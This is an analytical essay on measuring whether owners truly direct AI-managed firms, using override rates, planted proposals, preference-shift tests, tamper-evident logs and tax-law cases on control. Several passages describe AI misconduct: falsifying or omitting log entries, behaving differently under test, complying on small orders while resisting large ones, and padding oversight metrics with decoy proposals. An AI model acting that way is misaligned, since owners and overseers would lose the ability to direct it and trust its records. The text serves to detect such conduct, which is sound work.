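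Owners may not be able to say where a wish came from. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

An assessor can measure the AI's influence on the owner's wishes by having her write down what she wants before she hears from the AI, and again afterwards. If the assessor also randomizes the position the AI takes, he can estimate how much its advice changes her wishes and how much her wishes change what the firm does. An owner has the most control when her wishes have a large effect on the firm and the AI's advice has a small effect on her wishes, or at least a larger one when its reasons are good than when they are bad. However, if she has read weekly summaries from the AI for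 five years, it may already have shaped what she writes before hearing its advice.

### Wishes the firm can't afford

An owner whose AI obeys every instruction may still have little practical choice if competition is fierce. Suppose closing on Sundays would cost the tea shop $300 a week. An owner who makes $1,000 a week can afford that if she values her Sundays enough. An owner whose rivals have driven her profit down to $200 would lose money every week. Both shops would close on Sundays if their owners asked, so b would be the same for both, but only the first owner could keep closing on Sundays for long.

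The owners of ordinary shops face the same problem. AI may make it worse, because the faster the other work gets, the more a firm can speed up by leaving the owner out. Pistillo and colleagues make this argument about AI companies, where automating most of the research turns the remaining human steps into bottlenecks. Suppose a firm takes eight days to prepare a new product and the owner takes two days to approve it. Skipping her approval would make the process 1.25 times as fast. If AI cuts the preparation to half a day, skipping her approval would make it five times as fast.

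How much that matters depends on the market. Pistillo and colleagues write about companies that expect an early lead to become a lasting one. A tea shop won't lose customers because it took two days to approve a new blend, but a firm that trades securities might lose them over a similar delay. The argument also applies mainly to approvals, since an owner who sets a goal once a year slows the firm very little, however fast the AI works.

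An assessor should report whether the firm obeyed each tested wish and what the wish cost. If a firm changes its free samples at a cost of $40 a week, we learn little about whether its owner could afford to make it treat its suppliers more generously. Testing instructions with different costs would show roughly how far the firm can follow its owner's wishes and still survive.

The owner may also depend on the AI alone to tell her what she can afford. If it warns her that closing on Sundays would ruin the shop, she will probably drop the idea, and the log will contain no instruction and no refusal. The warning might be right. She could check it by asking an accountant who doesn't use the same AI, or by closing for four Sundays and looking at the bank balance.

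### From free samples to the sale of the firm

An AI that obeys requests about free samples might not obey an order to sell the business. This is hard to check with the test because a coin flip decides which version of an instruction the owner gives, so she has to be willing to see either one carried out. That excludes most of the decisions she cares about, such as whether to dissolve a profitable firm.

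Project Deal gives a mild example of the problem. The agents readily changed their tone, but asking them to bargain hard had no measurable effect on prices, probably because an agent controls its own tone completely, while a price also depends on the other party. An assessor who had tested only tone would have overestimated how much these owners could change.

An AI might also resist on larger matters. Pistillo and colleagues point out that AI agents have already got around restrictions meant to contain them, and that models are increasingly able to recognise a test and behave differently during it. An AI with its own aims would have little reason to disobey an order about free samples, and much more reason to disobey an order to hand over the bank account. We would expect both such an AI and a loyal one to comply perfectly with 40 weeks of small requests.

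The assessor can narrow the gap by raising the stakes in steps, perhaps moving from samples to a one-day spending freeze, then to a change of main supplier for a month. Including requests that go against the AI's own recommendation would help, since an AI that complies only when it already agrees isn't following its owner. Replaying past decisions with a copy of the AI would allow bolder instructions, such as closing a branch. But the copy might recognise the replay as a test, and its answers wouldn't show whether the real firm would carry out the instructions.

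The owner can also rehearse some large decisions, such as terminating the AI. She could switch it off for a weekend while someone else runs the shop, which would be better evidence that she can terminate it than the sworn statement the Delaware draft requires.

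## Who holds the data, and who could get access to it?

An owner who wants to test her own firm can demand many of the records she needs, but an outside assessor has to find out who holds them and persuade the holder to share them.

| Holder | Records | Who can see them now | Signals they support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | Funds' votes, large holdings | Anyone | Voting, shareholders' attention |
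| Brokers and vote processors | Each account's votes and trades | Account holders, and a few researchers under confidentiality agreements | Voting, portfolio gap |
| Firms | Decision logs, board minutes | Owners, to varying degrees, and sometimes regulators | Override rate, catch rate, time, preference-shift test |
| AI providers | Prompts, approvals, interruptions, model updates | The provider, and customers for their own sessions | Override rate, time, preference-shift test |

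None of these holders routinely records what the owner would have chosen without advice, so the assessor usually has to get that from the owner for the portfolio gap and the preference-shift test.

### Votes, holdings and ownership

US mutual funds have had to publish their votes in a filing called Form N-PX since 2003, according to the SEC's rule in the Federal Register (2022). Amendments to the form also make funds disclose how many shares they voted and how many they had lent out and not recalled for the vote (Vedder Price, *SEC Adopts Enhanced Proxy Voting Reporting Requirements for Funds and Managers*). A fund can't vote shares it has lent, so if it owns a million shares and has lent out 600,000 on the record date, it has given up more than half of its voting power. A list of its votes for and against would not show this.

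The form is still in use, and in April 2026 the SEC asked for comments on extending it (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, Federal Register, 2026). But it may record fewer votes in future, because the SEC now lets advisers to index funds stop voting, as Almazora reported. Dechert's *SEC's Daly Renews Call for Engagement on Advisers Voting Proxies* (2026) says that an SEC official had already described, in a January speech, circumstances in which advisers may decide not to vote. Each form covers the year to 30 June and is due by 31 August, so a vote in early July can stay unpublished for almost 14 months.

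Large investment managers also report their holdings. The threshold was $100 million in certain shares when Troutman Pepper (2021) described the rule. These reports help an assessor work out who could have changed a result, or which shareholders a crisis in another industry might have distracted. But they cover shares in listed companies, and the known AI-managed firms are small private businesses.

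Even finding out who owns those firms can be hard. In August 2026 the US Treasury permanently exempted US companies from reporting the people who ultimately own or control them, and announced that it would delete what US persons had already reported (U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The Treasury's reason was the burden on small businesses. Some companies formed abroad still have to report, but only about owners who aren't US persons (Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*).

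The register was never open to the public, and it would have shown only who held title or control on paper. But an assessor needs to know who owns which firms before comparing firms with the same owner, or checking whether someone with twenty AI-managed firms is rubber-stamping decisions in all of them.

Brokers and vote processors hold details that public records leave out, such as how a particular shareholder voted and whether she later sold her shares. An assessor could ask shareholders to download and share their own records instead of negotiating with a vote processor such as Broadridge. That deals with consent, but volunteers probably pay more attention to voting than most shareholders do.

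### What shareholders can demand in Delaware

The member of an AIC could see all the AIC's records, but the member would itself be a company, and its shareholders might have much weaker rights. If that company were a Delaware corporation, its shareholders would have to use Section 220 of the state's corporation law, which the legislature narrowed in March 2025.

Section 220 now defines nine kinds of "books and records" that shareholders can inspect for a proper purpose, including board minutes, materials given to the board and annual financial statements (Reed Smith, *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets Senate Bill 21's Amended Books and Records*). A log of an AI's decisions isn't on the list, though a copy given to the board could count as board material. Informal emails aren't on it either (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands*, 2025).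 A shareholder who wants other records has to show a compelling need for them and provide clear and convincing evidence that they are necessary, according to Zeberkiewicz and Mammarella (2025), one of whom helped draft the amendments.

The first ruling on the new law, *Moran v. Unation, Inc* (Wright, 2025), suggests another way to get access to a log. Robert Moran, Unation's largest outside shareholder and former chief executive, alleged that the chairman had refused to give him detailed financial statements even while Moran held that job. Unation didn't defend the case, so the court accepted his factual claims and granted him nearly all the records he wanted.

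If a company lacks minutes or certain other records, the court can order it to produce a "functional equivalent", meaning a document from which a reasonable reader would learn substantially the same things. If directors approve an AI's proposals in an app and never write minutes, a shareholder could argue that the app's log is the functional equivalent.

Companies have a reason to keep thorough minutes, since good formal records make it harder for shareholders to get other records. If an AI writes those minutes, a shareholder may receive the AI's account of events and have no right to the records that would contradict it.

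A shareholder who obtains a log may not be free to share it. Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) explains that companies can put reasonable restrictions on how the records are used and distributed, and can black out anything unrelated to the shareholder's purpose. These limits protect trade secrets such as suppliers' prices, but they could keep the log from researchers.

### A minimum decision log

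An assessor can calculate most of the signals from a short log if each entry contains the right details. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call for an auditable chain that runs from the source data through the recommendation, decision and action to the effect. A small firm could manage with seven fields. Here is an invented entry for the tea shop:

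| Field | Entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Renew the storeroom lease for three years | Lets the assessor count proposals and group related ones |
| Stakes | $43,200 in rent, with no right to leave early | Separates leases from $20 refunds |
| Message to the owner | 60-word summary, with a link to the 14-page lease | Shows whether she could have spotted a problem |
| Response | Override: renew for one year only | Gives the override rate |
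| Time taken | Answered after 26 hours; message open for four minutes; lease not opened | Separates delay from reading time |
| Who or what responded | The owner, by hand | Separates her decisions from standing instructions |
| What the firm did | Signed a one-year lease two days later; the bank statement shows the first $1,200 payment | Shows whether the override had any effect |

She never opened the lease, but her objection is still good evidence of direction. She objected to the lease's length, which was in the summary, and the firm did what she asked. If she had approved the lease after the same four minutes, the assessor would have learned much less, because page 11 could have contained an unpleasant clause she hadn't read.

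The log should save the exact message the owner received, since a later summary could mention a risk that the original left out. It also needs to record proposals that a standing instruction settled and instructions the owner gave unprompted, such as a request to stop discounts. The assessor has to keep the list of planted proposals separately, where neither the owner nor the AI can read it.

Keeping such a log takes little work, because software can fill in most of it. Privacy is a bigger problem, since entries may name customers, staff or suppliers. For many purposes the firm could give researchers only the type of decision, the amount, the response and the times, and let an auditor inspect the full entries on its premises.

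### Which firms the EU's logging rules will reach

The EU's AI Act will require some firms to keep logs, depending on what their AI does rather than how much of the firm it runs. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists the uses that can make a system high-risk. Those most likely to apply to an ordinary business involve employment, and include selecting job applicants, deciding on promotions and dismissals, and monitoring staff. *Annex III* also lists assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance.

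A tea shop with no staff would probably fall outside the rules even if its AI made every decision. If the AI began screening applicants for a shop assistant job, the rules would cover the screening, though not obviously its choice of suppliers. The European Commission's *Employment* similarly treats a program that assigns shifts based on workers' punctuality and customer ratings as high-risk, but not one that tracks parcels.

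Under the draft guidelines described in Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*, a firm can't avoid the rules by having a person approve the AI's decisions. In one of the Commission's examples, people at a ride-hailing company formally oversee drivers' pay, but the algorithm sets it in practice and appeals rarely change anything. The example distinguishes formal from real authority, but for managers rather than owners.

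These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III (National Law Review). For high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

Even then, the logs may contain little about owners. They are meant to help people find risks and monitor the system. Article 12 explicitly requires logs to name the people who checked a result only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. A hiring system's log could therefore be lawful without recording whether the owner approved any of the hires.

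The European Commission's *Article 26* requires firms that use high-risk AI systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The systems' providers have the same minimum (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). An assessor who arrives in December might therefore find no logs from before June, and that record is too short to show whether an owner who makes a few large decisions a year directs the firm. Firms must cooperate with the authorities, but these articles give shareholders and researchers no right to read the logs.

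The duty to assign competent people to oversee the system may produce more useful records. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* argues that firms need more than an organisational chart to prove oversight. It calls for a named reviewer, the decisions that person can make, what triggers an intervention, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. A firm that kept all this for its hiring system would already have much of what a minimum decision log requires.

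### When the AI writes the log

An AI that runs a firm may also write the record of how it did so. It could leave out a decision, or report that it had cancelled a discount when it had continued it under another name. It might also make honest mistakes, such as recording an order as complete when the payment failed.

The simplest protection is to have software other than the AI keep the records. The approval app can save each message and the owner's answer, and the bank can supply the payment records. The AI then writes only the proposal and the reasons for it, which the assessor treats as the AI's argument rather than as fact about why the firm acted.

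The software can also make later changes to the log easy to detect. Each entry would contain a short code calculated from the entry before it, so altering an old entry would change the codes that follow. Somebody outside the firm who held a copy of the latest code could then detect the change. This would not expose an entry that was false from the start.

To catch false entries, the assessor can check a random sample against records outside the log, such as bank statements and suppliers' invoices. If all 30 entries in a sample match, the true share of false ones is probably below 10%. But this check can't reveal decisions that were never logged. To find those, the assessor has to start from the bank statement and look for each payment in the log. Suppose the shop made 400 payments last year, and six of the 40 the assessor checks have no entry. Then around 15% of all payments are probably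 missing from the log, though the true figure could be anywhere from 6% to 30%.

Checking those 70 items at ten minutes each would take about 12 hours. That's a lot for a tea shop to pay for every year, but reasonable before a sale or during a research study. Some decisions, such as ignoring a customer's complaint, leave no payment to check, so the assessor would also have to contact some customers.

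### Analysis by AI providers

AI providers could study thousands of firms without asking each one for its log. Anthropic's study of planning and execution decisions in Claude Code shows how this might work. It covered about 235,000 people and used what Anthropic calls a privacy-preserving analysis. A language model labelled the sessions, and the researchers checked its labels against data the software had recorded automatically. Over 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code did contain code changes.

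That check is reassuring about code, but no automatic record shows who really made a decision. A provider could ask a sample of owners to label their own decisions and compare their labels with the model's. Accuracy matters a good deal when vetoes are rare. Suppose an owner vetoes 3% of proposals, and the model correctly labels 90% of her vetoes but also labels 2% of her approvals as vetoes. Her measured veto rate would be about 4.6%, more than 50% above the true rate. An owner who never vetoed anything would appear to veto 2% of proposals.

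Anthropic's study also left out non-interactive use, in which Claude works without a person in the conversation. Much of an AI-managed firm's activity would be non-interactive. The study couldn't observe what happened after a session either, and an assessor has to know whether the firm obeyed.

Privacy would be harder to protect than it was with 235,000 people. If a provider has only four customers with AI-managed shops, publishing their average override rate could reveal a lot about each of them, especially to the other three. A rule against publishing results for fewer than 50 firms would solve this, but for now it might prevent any publication.

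The provider sells AI managers, so it also won't be keen to report that its customers direct nothing. Outside researchers could reduce this problem if they wrote the questions and labelling instructions in advance and the provider agreed to publish every result. They would still rely on the provider to run the analysis honestly.

### Access for vetted researchers

The EU's Digital Services Act offers a model for letting outsiders see the data themselves. Approved researchers can request unpublished data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must belong to a research institution, protect the data, study "systemic risks" and publish their results free of charge, according to guidance from the European Commission (2025).

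So far the route has been very slow. Researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 2026 without getting any data, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). That month the Commission and national regulators met the companies to help launch the first requests (European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). But regulators still had not approved any requests by mid-September, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), notes on a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller.

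One team applied for TikTok's data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and was refused in February 2026. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) reports that the application failed on five of seven points. Among other things, the team hadn't sufficiently shown its independence from commercial interests or justified the data and periods it asked for. Strict vetting is reasonable for data about millions of people, but passing it takes time and expertise that a small research group may not have.

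On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA, making it the first AI chatbot under these rules (Hajdari 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). It has to comply by January 2027 (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*). Researchers may then be able to request some of OpenAI's data, but probably not to study who directs tea shops, because the designation concerns ChatGPT as a search engine and the law's systemic risks are matters such as illegal content, elections and the protection of children.

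A similar law for AI managers would need a different threshold. An AI that ran 10,000 firms, each with one owner, might have only 10,000 users, far below 45 million. The threshold could instead be based on the number of firms an AI manages, or on their total sales.

The most valuable data might come from the providers' own experiments, which an assessor could hardly run alone. Weller noted that researchers want records of the tests in which platforms show different users different versions of a feature. If a provider gave a new model to a random half of the firms it manages, similar records would show how much the model changed the firms' conduct without any request from their owners.

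Companies will object that these records contain trade secrets. Platforms likewise argued that their data was too sensitive for researchers, although Weller pointed out that they regularly sell it to customers. The objection is stronger for an AI manager because its records could include the prices and plans of competing firms. Researchers could work on the provider's computers and take away only totals, as long as someone checked that no total revealed a single firm's plans.

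### Official surveys

Statistical agencies can survey firms regardless of which AI the firms use. In its Management and Organizational Practices Survey, the US Census Bureau has asked manufacturing plants where decisions such as hiring are made, and how much a plant can spend on equipment without approval from headquarters. These questions are about formal and real authority, and they would need little change to cover AI-managed firms. An agency could ask an owner how much the AI may spend without her approval, when she last reversed one of its decisions, and what happened next.

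Unlike a university or an AI company, the Bureau can legally require firms to answer, must keep each firm's answers confidential, and lets approved researchers analyse them in secure centres. Because it chooses the sample, it would also reach owners who would not volunteer for a study that might show they do little.

AI-managed firms are still rare. If one firm in 10,000 were AI-managed, a survey of 50,000 would include only about five. It would be cheaper to put one screening question in a larger survey, such as the Bureau's regular survey of business conditions, which already asks firms about their use of AI. The agency could then send the longer set of questions only to firms that said AI made most of their operating decisions.

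Owners may also overstate their role, so a question like "Do you direct your firm?" would be nearly useless. It is better to ask for the date and outcome of the last decision they reversed, because the agency can check a few hundred firms' answers against their logs. In a firm where AI does the paperwork, the AI may well fill in the form, so an interviewer should telephone at least some of the owners in the sample.

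## Can the signals be combined into a verdict, and can they be faked?

In a hypothetical case, an assessor has the records of three tea shops run by the same AI product. Nora, Ruth and Paul each own 40% of a different shop. Each shop's two other owners, with 35% and 25%, vote on major plans and leave everything else to the 40% owner.

Nora reviews the AI's messages every morning and rejects many of them, mostly over the wording of emails and the colour of ribbons. Ruth wrote a page of rules when she bought her shop, checks in for half an hour a week and rarely rejects anything. Paul approves everything, leaves the approval page open while he watches television, and has a standing instruction that his votes follow the AI's recommendations.

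| | Nora | Ruth | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 30% | 2% | 0% |
| Catch rate (20 planted proposals) | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| Votes cast | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Logged hours a week | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Distance between the owner's budget and the AI's | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Preference-shift result (percentage points) | 10 | 85 | 0 |

Paul's budget is identical to the AI's because he asked the AI to fill in the form. For the preference-shift test, the assessor listed 40 possible changes to prices, products and suppliers, offered each owner a small payment for 20 of them chosen at random, and told the AI nothing. Ruth's shop made 18 of the 20 paid changes and one of the 20 unpaid ones, a difference of 85 percentage points. Nora's shop made three paid changes and one unpaid, a difference of 10 points, and Paul's made one of each, a difference of zero.

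### Adding the signals up

To get a single score, the assessor could put every signal on a scale from 0 to 100 and take the average. Suppose a 30% override rate and five hours a week each score 100, and the budget score is 100 minus the distance. Nora then scores 73, Paul 50 and Ruth 49. Ruth comes last even though she is the only one whose wishes make much difference to her shop's prices, products and suppliers.

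A slightly different scale would put Ruth above Paul, but Nora's lead over Ruth is much larger. If the other five signals were weighted equally, the preference-shift result would need about 37% of the total weight, more than twice its equal share, for Ruth to overtake Nora.

Changing the weights also leaves a deeper problem. In a sum, high marks on one signal make up for low marks on another, but long hours don't make up for a firm that ignores its owner. Unless the AI anticipates her wishes, the chance that a new wish changes what the shop does is closer to a product:

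N × S × C,

where N is the chance that the owner notices the shop is doing something else, S is the chance that she then asks for a change, and C is the chance that the shop complies. Nora's 10 points could come from 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.33. If she worked longer hours and noticed everything, the result would still be only 20 points. Paul's N is zero, so his result is zero even if his AI would obey any order he gave.

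The preference-shift result should weigh most because it measures the whole product, while the other signals mostly concern single steps. Those signals still help explain the result. Paul's catch rate suggests that he isn't reading the proposals, which an assessor couldn't tell from his logged hours. Nora caught 60% of the planted proposals, so inattention alone probably doesn't explain her low result, and the assessor should look at what happened to her requests.

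The preference-shift result shouldn't always outweigh the other evidence, though. With 20 changes in each group, Nora's 10 points have a margin of error of about 18 points either way. If the assessor had tested only free samples, a good result would count for little against a bank statement showing that the shop took out a loan its owner had vetoed.

The OECD, which publishes some single scores itself, cites the argument that they are easier to interpret than many separate indicators, but warns that users often misread them because they can't see how the figures were produced. A regulator with 10,000 AI-managed shops to watch might reasonably want a score to decide which to inspect, but if it used this one, it would send inspectors to Ruth and not to Nora.

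### Counting the same evidence twice

Several signals that agree can also make an assessor too confident. Suppose the assessor starts with even odds that Nora directs her shop, and thinks her hours, votes and override rate are each twice as likely for a directing owner as for a nominal one. If the three signals were independent, the odds would become 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89%. But all three may come from Nora's habit of opening the app every morning. In that case they provide little more evidence than one signal would, and the probability is nearer 67%.

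A standard formula gives a rough idea of the loss. If n signals have errors that all correlate with each other by ρ, averaging them reduces the error only as much as averaging

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent signals would. Five signals with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.5 independent ones. Adding 20 more of the same kind raises that only to about 1.6.

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) reports experiments in which people received overlapping pieces of information. Many of them counted the overlap twice, so their beliefs swung too far. On a scale from 0 (fully allowing for the overlap) to 1 (ignoring it), the median among 47 participants was 0.68. Raising the stakes barely changed the median (0.65), but in a simpler version of the task it was 0.

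An assessor can simplify the task by grouping signals that share a cause or source and counting each group once. Nora's hours, votes and overrides would form one group. If the AI writes the decision log, all the signals calculated from it also belong in one group, because a false log would make them all unreliable. Bank statements and the assessor's planted proposals add more evidence, since their errors have different causes.

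### A verdict for each kind of decision

Nora's 10 points cover prices, products and suppliers, which she seldom mentions. Suppose the assessor also runs the test on packaging:

| Preference-shift result | Nora | Ruth | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | 90 | 70 | 0 |
| Prices and products | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Suppliers | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| Borrowing and selling the shop | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

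Nora directs her shop's packaging but has little influence on the other decisions the assessor tested. Averaging the rows would hide this difference, and the average would depend on how many packaging questions the assessor happened to include. The verdict should also list control over borrowing as undetermined, since the assessor hasn't tested it.

In each row, a figure with its margin of error is better than a yes or no. With a pass mark of 50 points, an owner at 51 would count as directing her firm and one at 49 as a figurehead, although no realistic test could tell them apart. With ten changes in each group, the margins here are mostly between 20 and 30 points, which is larger than the difference between Ruth's 80 and 90 but smaller than the difference between Ruth and Nora.

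British tax law has dealt with divided control for more than a century. A company registered abroad counts as resident in the UK if its "central management and control" is there. In the 1906 case that established this rule, the directors of De Beers in Kimberley, South Africa, ran the diamond mines and could spend up to £25,000 on their own authority. Directors in London controlled the diamond contracts, the use of profits and the appointment of directors, so the House of Lords held that the company was resident in the UK. Two tax commissioners later argued that a South African court would have found control in South Africa as well, and the Court of Appeal repeated the passage in *Geoffrey Richard Haworth & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025).

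HMRC, the UK tax authority, also considers control by subject. It looks at whether a subsidiary's directors decide on investment, production, marketing and procurement without referring to the parent company (*INTM120200*, a page of HMRC's manual). In a 1953 case, the Court of Appeal took the view that a company is resident wherever people exercise controlling power "to a substantial degree" (*INTM120060*). But the courts still haven't set out a general rule for divided control, according to *INTM120130*.

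### When does a board decide, and when does it rubber-stamp?

In the typical tax case, directors abroad have formal authority over a company, but a parent company or adviser in Britain has told them what it would like them to do. An owner who receives proposals from an AI is in a similar position to those directors. The tax consequences depend on whether the directors made the decisions. In one early case, the boards of three Kenyan companies plainly didn't, because they stood aside while the parent company ran the businesses from London.

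The Court of Appeal's *Wood & Anor v Inspector of Taxes* (2006), usually known as Wood v Holden, was much less clear-cut. A couple were selling their chain of greetings card shops, and their advisers, Price Waterhouse, designed a scheme to avoid the tax. Under the scheme, a Dutch company bought almost half the business for £23.7 million in July 1996 and sold its stake three months later for £30.8 million. Its only director was a trust company owned by the bank ABN AMRO. If someone in Britain was really managing the Dutch company, the couple owed more than £12 million.

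The tax commissioners who first heard the case ruled against the couple. They found no evidence that the director had considered how the £23.7 million figure was reached, and thought it had simply gone along with the couple's wishes. The High Court and the Court of Appeal disagreed. The director's representatives had signed the documents, so they must have decided to, and nobody had dictated the decision to them. The Court of Appeal held that a decision still counts as one even if it is badly informed. The director could have refused, and before the second sale it had itself engaged Price Waterhouse and received two written reports.

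A board that follows advice may therefore still be deciding. Price Waterhouse expected the director to accept its proposals, but there were good reasons to accept them, and a director can predictably accept good proposals without being a puppet. Ruth's 2% override rate should be read the same way, provided she would refuse a proposal she disliked. HMRC even accepts that somebody can exercise control through "passive oversight", with no minimum of active involvement.

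The Court of Appeal's *HMRC v Development Securities plc & others* (2020) reached the opposite result. In 2004 a British property group set up three companies in Jersey to buy assets from it for far more than they were worth, hoping to save about £8 million in tax. The directors based in Jersey resigned once the purchases were complete, after less than six weeks in the role.

The directors' first board meeting ran from about 11 am to 4 pm, with a break for lunch. They took legal advice, telephoned the group's tax advisers about stamp duty and spotted a discrepancy in a notice period. But the tribunal that heard the evidence found that they had checked only whether the plan was lawful and had never discussed whether it was a good idea. Handwritten notes of the meetings referred to an "instruction" from the parent company. The formal minutes recorded that the directors had acted "after consideration",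 but the tribunal gave that phrase hardly any weight.

An appeal tribunal thought the long meeting and the telephone call showed that the directors had given the matter real consideration. The Court of Appeal said both were consistent with the directors only checking whether somebody else's decision was legal, and restored the first ruling. One of the three judges, Lord Justice Nugee, had serious doubts about that ruling's reasoning. He thought the parent's instruction explained why the directors had decided to go ahead, but didn't show that they had made no decision themselves. Lord Justice David Richards had no such doubts, and the third judge declined to comment on them. The appeal was about whether the appeal tribunal had good reasons for overturning the first ruling, so it didn't fully settle the question Nugee raised.

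Earlier British tax commissioners had considered it significant whether directors would have refused to do something improper or inadvisable, which is roughly what a catch rate on planted proposals measures. But the Jersey directors would have refused anything unlawful, and the tribunal still found that they hadn't made the decision. An owner who catches only planted frauds may likewise be checking legality and leaving the business to the AI. Some of the planted proposals should therefore be lawful plans that she doesn't want.

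An AI manager usually has no power to give its owner orders, so her position is closer to that of the Dutch company's director. The courts' test is also easier to pass than the counterfactual criterion. Courts would probably count an owner as deciding if she approved a proposal after glancing at a one-line summary, even if she would have approved almost anything. They wouldn't count Paul as deciding if he approved proposals without considering what they were.

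A 2025 Court of Appeal ruling on a different test is more relevant to AI-managed firms. In 2000, trustees in Mauritius sold shares for three British family trusts under a plan that the families and their advisers had made in Britain. A tax treaty required the courts to find the trusts' "place of effective management". The Court of Appeal accepted that the trustees had genuinely made decisions and followed their duties. It still placed the effective management in Britain, because the families had appointed the trustees expecting these decisions, and the trustees were following "a script which had been written by others". The Supreme Court has since refused permission to appeal (Simmons & Simmons' *Place of effective control for Tax Treaty purposes* (2025)). By that standard, an owner could consider every proposal honestly and still not be managing the firm if a software company had chosen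 her because she was sure to agree.

No single fact decides these cases. HMRC gives the factors no fixed weights, because factors that together settle one case may matter little in another. When it reviews a company, it considers who could instruct the directors, whether the directors have the standing and expertise to act on their own, and what happens between meetings. It tries to build a picture over time (HMRC's *INTM120180*). It also watches for "stooge" directors, recruited to give the appearance of control.

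### How to fake a directing owner

Owners may want to appear to direct their firms, either to save tax or to satisfy a rule that requires human oversight. The judges in Development Securities discussed a 2016 Australian case in which a man testified that he was the ultimate owner of several companies. The trial judge called his role "fake" and found that somebody else controlled the companies from Sydney. With an AI-managed firm, the AI's supplier may also want its customers to look more involved than they are.

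| Method | Signal it inflates | Signal that resists it |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting every tenth proposal to meet a quota | Override rate | Catch rate, compared with the false-alarm rate |
| Leaving the approval page open | Logged hours | Catch rate |
| Voting automatically | Turnout | Preference-shift test on the votes |
| An AI adding proposals that anyone would reject | Override rate | Preference-shift test |

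An owner who rejects every tenth proposal regardless of its content has a sensitivity of zero, as does one who rejects at random. Another owner could reach the same rejection rate by rejecting only proposals about trivial matters, such as ribbon colours. If she read those carefully, she might catch the planted ones and score above zero. The assessor would therefore also have to plant proposals about leases and loans, and report the results for trivial and major proposals separately.

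To test whether an owner votes automatically, the assessor can give her a reason to oppose the AI's next recommendation and see whether her vote changes. Paul's vote wouldn't change, because he doesn't read the recommendations.

The AI's decoys are more troublesome because the owner may sincerely believe that she is in charge. Suppose an AI sends 100 serious proposals, of which she vetoes two, and adds 20 absurd ones, such as selling tea at $900 a tin. If she vetoes all 20, her override rate rises from 2% to 18%, but the shop does what it would have done anyway. This could happen without anyone intending it. If a regulator required a 10% override rate and the supplier trained its AI to help customers comply, the AI might learn to send decoys.

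An assessor can detect decoys by comparing the signals. If this owner catches 20% of the assessor's planted proposals, the formula for congruence, 1 − 0.18 ÷ 0.20, gives about 0.1. That would mean she doesn't want around 90% of what her AI proposes, which is hard to believe if she is happy with the shop. Either the planted proposals were much harder to spot than the ones she vetoed, or many of the AI's proposals were never serious. The assessor can also check whether the AI ever does the kinds of things she vetoed when it doesn't need approval.

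The preference-shift test resists most of these tricks because it measures what the shop does, but an AI or an owner can still fake it. An AI that already plans to change suppliers in March could suggest in February that the owner request the change, and the log would show a request followed by obedience. This doesn't work if the assessor picks the changes at random. Paul could also pay attention for a month if he knew when the test was. Unannounced tests at irregular intervals make that more tiring, and if he had to pay attention all year, his involvement would be real.

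### When the owner's own AI does the overseeing

Suppose Nora gets tired of reading messages, so she subscribes to an AI assistant from another company and tells it what she cares about. Each week the assistant reads all 2,000 of the shop AI's proposals and vetoes 100, and Nora sees only a short report. Should an assessor count those vetoes as hers?

People have always directed firms through others. If Nora's accountant blocks a discount because she told him she dislikes discounts, we would say she blocked it. The director in Wood v Holden still made the decision even though it relied on advisers it had engaged. In Development Securities, by contrast, the tribunal pointed out that the Jersey directors had taken no advice of their own on the merits of the plan. An assistant that works for Nora alone could also give her far more influence than she had before, since no person could read 2,000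 proposals a week carefully.

However, Nora may not know about any of the 100 vetoes. Some will reflect the tendencies of whoever built the assistant, and the two AIs may miss the same problems. She also has two AIs to supervise. If she never checks the assistant, she could be an owner in name only, like Paul, even though her shop's log records many vetoes.

The UK Supreme Court split over a similar problem in 2010. A Mr Holland was a director of a company that was itself the director of other companies, and HMRC argued that he controlled those companies and was therefore in effect their director too. Three judges held that he had acted only as a director of the first company, and two disagreed, according to The In-House Lawyer's *De facto directors*. The case was about whether someone had taken on a director's role, so it can't settle whether Nora has influence, but it shows that acting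 through an intermediary can change whose act it is.

 

According to The In-House Lawyer, the majority reasoned that his role in the intermediate company could explain everything he did. Similarly, the assistant's default settings might explain everything it vetoes. The assessor can check by giving the same 2,000 proposals to a copy of the assistant that knows nothing about Nora. Suppose the copy repeats 85 of the 100 vetoes, mostly of things like duplicate invoices that almost any owner would refuse. Those vetoes protect Nora's money, but they aren't evidence that she directs the shop. The other 15, such as refusals of the novelty teas she hates, depend on what she told the assistant, so it seems fair to count them as hers.

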